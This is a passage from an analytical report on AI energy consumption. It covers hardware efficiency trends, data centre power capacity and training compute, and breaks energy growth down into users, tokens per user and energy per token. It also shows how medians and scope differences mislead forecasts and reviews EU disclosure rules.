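Other data give similar or lower rates. Epoch AI reports that since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold annual growth, so computing per watt rose by about 43% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, which hold an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that their power doubled each year, which implies that computing per watt rose by about 25% a year.

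Individual sites can depart from the trend. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, one of the world's largest AI sites in 2026, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent. When Epoch AI estimated the energy use of GPT-4o, it assumed 1,500 watts for an actual H100, including overhead. The New Carlisle site therefore seems to do no more computing per watt than a typical H100 installation did.

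Arithmetic per watt is an incomplete guide to the energy used in serving, because decode depends mainly on memory speed. Chung and colleagues found a median energy saving of 35% from the H100 to the B200. The chips are about two years apart, so energy efficiency improved by about 24% a year. The gain may be larger for agents. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index behind the estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

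Li's figures don't include energy, but they allow a rough calculation. If the installed chips became 40% more efficient that year, their power rose by a factor of 1.9, and each watt could handle about 2.5 times as much agent work. That is a far bigger gain than Chung and colleagues measured between chip generations, probably in part because their tests used a handful of GPUs and much shorter inputs.

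Better software and training let smaller models do the same work as larger ones. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Scientific American reports, a model with 3.8 billion could do it, and the price of that performance had fallen from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI finds that prices have fallen 9- to 900-fold a year across a range of performance levels. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so energy use has probably fallen by less.

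Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about six each year. Only part of this saving carries over to running the model. If developers split it evenly between a smaller model and less training text, the model would shrink by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) each year.

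These savings apply at a fixed level of ability. Someone satisfied with the best model of 2024 could now get similar answers for a small fraction of the energy, but many users move to newer, more capable models.

### Total power and electricity

The main series for totals measure different things, mostly capacity rather than electricity consumed.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
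| Power needed to train a frontier model | to 2025 | ×2 |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | since mid-2024 | ×2.3 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips | since 2022 | ×3.3 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | ×2.5 |
| Capacity to run agents | year to mid-2026 | ×4.6 |
| Google's electricity demand, all uses | 2025 | ×1.37 |

All but the last of these figures come from Epoch AI, and several draw on the same chip data, so they don't independently confirm one another. In that chip data, total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Dividing this by 1.4, to account for the 40% efficiency gain, suggests that the power capacity of all AI chips has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

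Growth in chip sales has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. They see signs of further slowing since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between chip generations.

Epoch AI estimated that all AI data centres had a combined power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. They don't run at full capacity all the time, but if they did, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year. That is more than the 192 terawatt-hours that Smith and colleagues estimate all American data centres used in 2024.

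Projections for the rest of the decade differ widely. The International Energy Agency expects AI data centres' power demand to double by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Doubling over four years means growth of about 19% a year. If demand doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold over the same period. Ostrovsky's extrapolation gives 100 gigawatts for American AI data centres alone by the end of the decade, over three times the world total in late 2025. Morales describes power grids as a tighter constraint than the supply of chips. An extrapolation from past growth doesn't account for this constraint, which may explain much of the gap between the projections.

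Google's actual electricity use rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, reaching about 3.5 times the 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Growth averaged 23% a year over those six years, so it has accelerated. But the total also covers search, video, ordinary cloud computing and offices, so AI's own electricity use could have grown much faster.

### Does growing model size outweigh the savings?

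In July 2026, Ostrovsky argued that bigger models outweigh the efficiency savings, but information Anthropic has published since then casts doubt on this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, often considerably fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers.

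Kaplan's figure is far below what earlier trends suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year later. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶, a twenty-fifth of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the trend follows the largest runs, while "most Claude models" includes small ones, and Anthropic's biggest models may have used more than 10²⁶.

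Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms rather than more computation alone, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a more capable model need not be much larger.

But a limit on training computation is not a limit on size, since

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

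Within 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model with 450 billion active parameters on up to 37 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion active parameters on up to 17 trillion tokens. Kaplan's statement rules out a very large model trained on a very large amount of text, but not a large model trained on less text.

Nesov originally assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which implies about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. At 120 tokens per parameter, the same computation would imply about 320 billion parameters. Anthropic has not published the ratio of tokens to parameters, so its disclosure narrows the range of plausible sizes but does not determine the exact one.

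Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Serving customers and running experiments must account for much of that increase, since final training runs of under 10²⁶ operations are too small to explain it. Ostrovsky himself notes that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training.

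### Dividing up the growth

A simple product separates the causes of growth in total energy use:

growth in total energy = growth in users × growth in tokens per user × growth in energy per token

Users can be counted, at least roughly. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's figures. That is an average of 2.4- to 3.3-fold a year, depending on when in 2023 the count starts. Applying the rate to all services, and using power capacity as a stand-in for energy, gives the following:

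| Factor | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | ×2.4–3.3 | reported, for ChatGPT only |
| Tokens per user | ×3–4 | calculated from total tokens and users |
| Energy per token | ×0.20–0.24 | calculated from power and total tokens |
| Total | ×2.0–2.4 | estimated from power capacity |

With values near the middle of each range, total energy use grows by a factor of about 2.2 (3 × 3.3 × 0.22). The number of users and the tokens per user each grow roughly threefold, but energy per token falls by about four fifths, which offsets most of that growth.

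The conclusion that energy per token has fallen holds even if the tenfold growth in tokens is only approximate. Energy per token would have risen only if token volume had grown more slowly than power, which grew 2.4-fold a year, and the number of users alone grew about that fast. On this evidence, Ostrovsky is right that total energy demand has grown faster than efficiency, but the increase comes from people using the models more rather than from each token taking more energy.

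Google's data allow a partial check because the company reports both tokens and electricity. Suppose AI used a tenth of Google's electricity in 2024 and all of the 37% increase in 2025 went to AI. AI's electricity use would then have grown 4.7-fold, less than half as much as Google's token volume, so energy per token would have fallen. It could have held steady only if AI's share in 2024 was about 4% or less, assuming the rest of Google's electricity use didn't shrink. The token growth covers a slightly later period, but a fall in energy per token is consistent with the 33-fold fall Google reported for its median prompt.

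Model size is hidden inside the energy-per-token factor:

energy per token = hardware efficiency (×0.71) × everything else (×0.31)

The hardware term is the 40% annual gain. The remaining factor of 0.31 combines the effects of model size, software, batching, and the kinds of tokens that services process, and no available data series separates them.

A change in the kind of tokens processed could account for much of the fall in average energy per token. Estimates from users' logs are about 60 Wh per million tokens for an agent and about 240 for a chat service. The agent's figure is lower mainly because most of its tokens are cached input. A large shift from chat to agents would cut average energy per token by up to a factor of four, even if no model or chip became more efficient. Published token totals don't separate cached input from fresh, so the average model could have become larger without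 the effect showing in the energy figures.

A deliberately high guess about growth in model size gives an upper limit on its effect on energy use. If the average number of active parameters had risen tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year, energy per token would have risen by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9 a year, based on the exponents measured for dense models (0.39 to 0.91). At the top of that range, model size would have contributed about as much to the growth in energy use as the rise in the number of users. The open models in the table show no sign of growth on that scale, since their active parameters have mostly held steady or fallen.

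## How far a few reported models can be extrapolated

Anyone forecasting how much energy a query will use next year has only a few published figures to work from. Most describe different services at about the same time, and only Google has reported a change over time for one service.

### A line through two points

Google's median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024 and 0.24 Wh in May 2025, a 33-fold fall. Extrapolating that rate gives implausible figures in both directions. If energy use kept falling 33-fold every year, the median prompt would use 0.007 Wh in May 2026 and 0.0002 Wh (about 0.8 J) in May 2027. In Chung and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 235B-A22B needed at least 0.4 J of GPU energy per token, so 0.8 J would cover a reply of only about two tokens. Extended backward, the same rate implies 260 Wh per prompt in May 2023, nearly 90 times de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT that year.

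Two data points can't show whether a quantity is falling at a constant rate or levelling off. Suppose part of the energy per prompt is fixed and only the rest shrinks by a constant factor each year. The table gives the energy per prompt in watt-hours.

| Assumed floor | May 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 Wh | 7.9 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
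| 0.2 Wh | 7.9 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three curves fit Google's data perfectly, yet their predictions for 2026 differ by a factor of almost 30.

A constant rate is unlikely because a company can make many of these gains only once or twice. Google attributes a factor of 1.4 to keeping its machines busier. If they had been busy 50% of the time, that gain would have raised the figure to 70%. A second such gain would raise it to 98%, and a third would be impossible. Cooling and power losses add only 9% to the energy Google's computers use, so eliminating them would save about 8% of the total. A developer can switch from a dense model to an MoE model once, and can halve the precision of the weights only a few times before the answers get worse.

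Chip efficiency has improved more steadily, by 40% a year. If Google's figure changed only at that rate, it would fall to 0.17 Wh in 2026 and 0.12 Wh in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than 500 times the one from the straight extrapolation, though better algorithms could lower it and longer replies could raise it. In a footnote on its sustainability website, Google calls the comparison a "point-in-time analysis" and warns that the figure may change with new models, new designs and users' behaviour.

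### Figures that count different things

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical GPT-4o query used 0.3 Wh. In July 2026 Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, gave 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The second figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, while the first covers only running it, so the two should not be read as a doubling in 17 months.

Ostrovsky doesn't give the size of that share, and the apparent trend depends on it:

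| Development's share of the 0.6 Wh | Energy to run the model | Change from 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 Wh | doubled |
| 50% | 0.3 Wh | none |
| 70% | 0.18 Wh | down 40% |

The last row is plausible. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that research and development took 64.5% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and final training runs another 5.7%, about 70% in total. Ostrovsky also estimates that a response takes roughly 100 trillion operations, the same as in the 2025 calculation. This suggests that much of the increase comes from the wider boundary rather than a larger model.

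Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. Google said in 2009 that a web search used about 0.3 Wh, and Ebert and colleagues note that a median Gemini prompt uses 20% less. They accept that the two numbers are hard to compare, but use them to estimate that energy for Google searches would have risen sixfold if every search in 2025 had used Gemini. Their inputs (792 billion searches a year at 0.3 Wh, then 5 trillion at 0.24 Wh) give a fivefold rise in energy and a sixfold rise in the number of searches. Even the fivefold figure is right only if the average search would use as much energy as the median Gemini prompt.

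### Medians that hide the growth

Suppose 99% of a service's prompts are short chats that use 0.3 Wh each, and 1% go to agents that use 150 Wh each. The mean is

0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 150 = 1.8 Wh,

while the median is 0.3 Wh. The agents account for 83% of the energy without affecting the median at all.

Suppose that a year later each chat uses half as much energy and agents' share of prompts has grown to 2%. The median falls to 0.15 Wh and the mean rises to 3.1 Wh. A forecaster who had only the medians would predict falling energy use, even though mean energy per prompt had risen by three quarters.

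News reports can add errors. Fast Company Middle East reports that Hausfather's median prompt used around 150 kilowatt-hours, or 600 times as much as a chatbot query. The ratio shows that the unit should be watt-hours. The figure also matches his total energy divided by his number of prompts, so it is a mean, not a median.

Choosing an unrepresentative query has a similar effect on estimates of total energy. Jegham and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 uses 18 Wh for a medium-length prompt. Ebert and colleagues apply that estimate to 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day and get 16 terawatt-hours a year, enough for over a million American homes. With Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, the same requests would use 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, enough for about 30,000 homes. The first total is probably much too high, since many requests come from free users and involve little reasoning. The second depends on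 an average that Altman never defined.

### Several causes at once

Newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, sparsity, chips, serving software and reply length all at once. Suppose a company's new model uses about half as much energy per query as the old one. Very different histories could lead to that result:

| Effect on energy per query | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Size and sparsity | ×3 | ×0.5 |
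| Chips | ×0.65 | ×0.65 |
| Software and batching | ×0.25 | ×0.5 |
| Reply length | ×1 | ×3 |
| Total | ×0.49 | ×0.49 |

Two different histories could produce the same figures for energy per query. In history A, the model grew, but better software offset the added energy use. In history B, the model shrank, but its longer replies used up much of the energy saved. The two histories lead to opposite forecasts if the company's next model is larger.

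Adding a few more AI models wouldn't help much to separate the causes of energy use. A regression with five causes and a baseline has six unknowns, so it can usually fit six AI models perfectly even if the energy figures are random. More data would help only if the causes varied independently, and companies often change models, chips and software within the same few months.

Experiments can separate the factors that affect energy use by changing one at a time, but their results can differ widely. Ebert and colleagues report that reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning on the AI Energy Score benchmark. Yang and Armour found a factor of only 3.7 in matched comparisons that used the same questions. The tests also used different prompts and serving methods, so neither ratio applies to every service. A forecast of a chatbot's energy use with reasoning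 would be about eight times higher using the first ratio than using the second.

### Open models and selective reporting

Researchers can run these experiments only on open models. Open models are probably fair proxies for closed ones when it comes to the effects of size and context length, because a GPU does the same arithmetic and reads the same amount of memory whether or not the developer has published the weights.

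Open models are a weaker guide to how much energy a particular closed service uses. Google serves Gemini on its own chips with its own software, and other companies may use attention designs they haven't described.

Companies also choose whether and when to report. Suppose energy per prompt fell tenfold at five companies and rose tenfold at five others. If only the first five reported, the public would see a tenfold fall, although increases were just as common. There is no direct evidence that any company withheld a bad result, but Google published its comparison after an unusually large improvement, so that comparison is a poor basis for guessing what happened at companies that published nothing.

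A benchmark's range can also widen when new models are added, even if no existing model becomes less efficient. On AI Energy Score, the ratio of the highest result to the lowest grew from about 62,000 in February 2025 to 343,000 that December, after the organisers added reasoning models.

### A forecast that fell seventyfold

One public forecast of AI's electricity use starts from the amount of human work that AI might do:

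electricity = workdays × tokens per workday × price per token × share of the price spent on running the model × electricity's share of that spending ÷ price of electricity

The forecaster first assumed about 140 million tokens for a person's eight-hour workday, at about $5 per million tokens. They cut these figures to about 10 million tokens and $1 per million after seeing data on agents doing analysts' work, which suggested 7 to 30 million tokens. The table shows the effect for AI doing the work of a billion people, 250 days a year. The first three rows use the forecast's central values for the other inputs: running the model accounts for 60% of the price, electricity is 12% of that running cost, and a kilowatt-hour costs 6 cents.

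| Tokens per workday | Energy assumption | Electricity per workday | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | $5 per million tokens | 840 kWh | 210,000 TWh |
| 10 million | $5 per million tokens | 60 kWh | 15,000 TWh |
| 10 million | $1 per million tokens | 12 kWh | 3,000 TWh |
| 10 million | 60 Wh per million tokens | 0.6 kWh | 150 TWh |

The world uses roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so the forecast fell from seven times the world's supply to a tenth of it. The lower token count accounts for a factor of 14 and the lower price for a factor of 5. The forecaster also raised the share of the world's work done by AI in the main scenario from about 3% to 50%, so the electricity needed in that scenario fell only about fourfold. This may be why energy still looks like a possible constraint in the revised version.

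The fourth row replaces the chain of prices with the 60 Wh per million tokens from Hausfather's logs, described at Skeptical Science. This lowers the result by another factor of 20. Hausfather's rate is also an estimate, so the fourth row isn't necessarily more accurate than the third. But because the two rows differ so much, better data on token counts would remove only part of the uncertainty. The token count is also very uncertain, since the revised forecast ranges from under a million to around 100 million per workday.

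### Which forecasts are reasonable

Physical relationships are a much better basis for extrapolation than a company's reported averages. An engineer who knows a model's dimensions and how its operator serves it can predict how much more arithmetic and memory traffic a longer input will need. That prediction should still hold next year for the same model on the same hardware, but it doesn't help with a closed successor whose size and attention design only the company knows.

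The figures for a short chat query from Google, Altman, Epoch AI, and Oviedo and colleagues also agree fairly well, at 0.24 to 0.34 Wh. They come from different sources and methods, so they are unlikely to all be wrong by a factor of ten. A forecaster can reasonably assume that a similar exchange with a similar model will use a few tenths of a watt-hour or less. All four figures describe roughly the same generation of models, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of change, and the agreement doesn't extend to agents.

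Total electricity use is easier to forecast over short periods, because companies take time to build data centres and connect them to the grid. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that Google's data centres used over 42 TWh in 2025, 11.8 TWh more than in 2024. If their use kept growing by 27–37% a year, as Google's overall demand did in 2024 and 2025, it would reach 53 to 58 TWh in 2026 and 139 to 203 TWh in 2030. The 2030 range would be wider if it allowed for growth outside 27–37%.

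Long extrapolations of computing's electricity use have failed badly before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, according to the energy analyst Amory Lovins, whom McKibben quotes in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*. In 2024, American data centres used 192 TWh, under 5% of the country's electricity. Today's forecasts are not necessarily wrong, since companies are already building some of the sites these forecasts depend on. Ostrovsky reports that Meta expects to open the first 1.7-gigawatt phase of a new data centre by early 2028. Forecasts that count such projects are more credible than those that extend a growth rate to the end of the decade.

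### The data that would help

Measuring a fixed workload repeatedly would show most directly whether models are becoming more efficient. Every quarter, an operator could run the same set of chats, long documents and coding tasks on its ordinary servers under normal load, then publish the energy used, the number of tokens and the success rate. If a new model used less energy per token but wrote three times as many tokens, the results would show both changes.

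Measurements on a fixed workload don't show changes in what people ask for. Tracking those changes requires total energy and tokens across a company's fleet, with fresh input, cached input and output counted separately. If companies also published active parameter counts, researchers could estimate how much of any change in energy use came from model size. Google reports its electricity use and has given a figure for its token volume, but it hasn't reported what share of the electricity goes to AI.

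No rule in force requires companies to publish all this. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Its Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*. The legal text focuses on development and, as Ebert and colleagues point out, doesn't mention inference.

A voluntary code, which most major AI companies have signed, gives more detail on what to record. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, include a form that asks for:

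- training energy in megawatt-hours, or "N/A" if the developer can't estimate it because a hardware or computing supplier hasn't provided critical information
- the number of operations the model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens
- the total number of parameters, to two significant figures

The form doesn't include active parameters, but the EU's AI Office could often estimate them from the operation count. At two operations per active parameter per token, a count of 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for 100,000 tokens would imply about 17 billion active parameters, if the context was short. Energy is harder to infer because an operation count doesn't account for memory traffic, batching or idle machines. Oliver and Bommasani limit the item to computation on the grounds that inference energy depends on more than the model. Each developer also chooses its own benchmark task,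 so the counts may not be comparable.

The public won't see most of these answers. The AI Office gets them only on request and must keep them confidential. Companies that build products on a model can learn which size band it falls into, but the top band is "over 1 trillion" parameters, which several open models have already reached.

The "N/A" option may also conflict with the law. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse developers from energy records that the AI Act requires. The European Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of the inquiry in October. The Ombudsman encouraged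 the Commission but did not order it to act.

Separate EU rules require data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use to a central database, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, reports that a 2024 law bars the Commission from releasing figures for individual sites. The published total for 2025, 20.7 TWh, comes from incomplete data, so a year-on-year increase could partly reflect more operators reporting. The totals also combine AI with other computing.

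In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres, and it plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The newsroom Lighthouse Reports objects that the A-to-G ratings are based on ratios instead of total consumption. A data centre that tripled its computing while cutting its PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 could earn a better efficiency grade while using 2.75 times as much electricity.

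The United States has no comparable federal requirement for AI models. Ebert and colleagues note that even California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, leaves out energy and computation.

The most promising EU project is a study of how to measure AI's energy use in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study will contribute to a measurement framework for the AI Act and to a possible energy label. A standard task and method would make companies' results comparable. For total energy use across a fleet of servers, *AI, Climate, and Transparency* recommends that developers report cumulative energy at the server level and that the public have access to the results. To calculate energy per token, outsiders would also need the number of tokens those servers processed.
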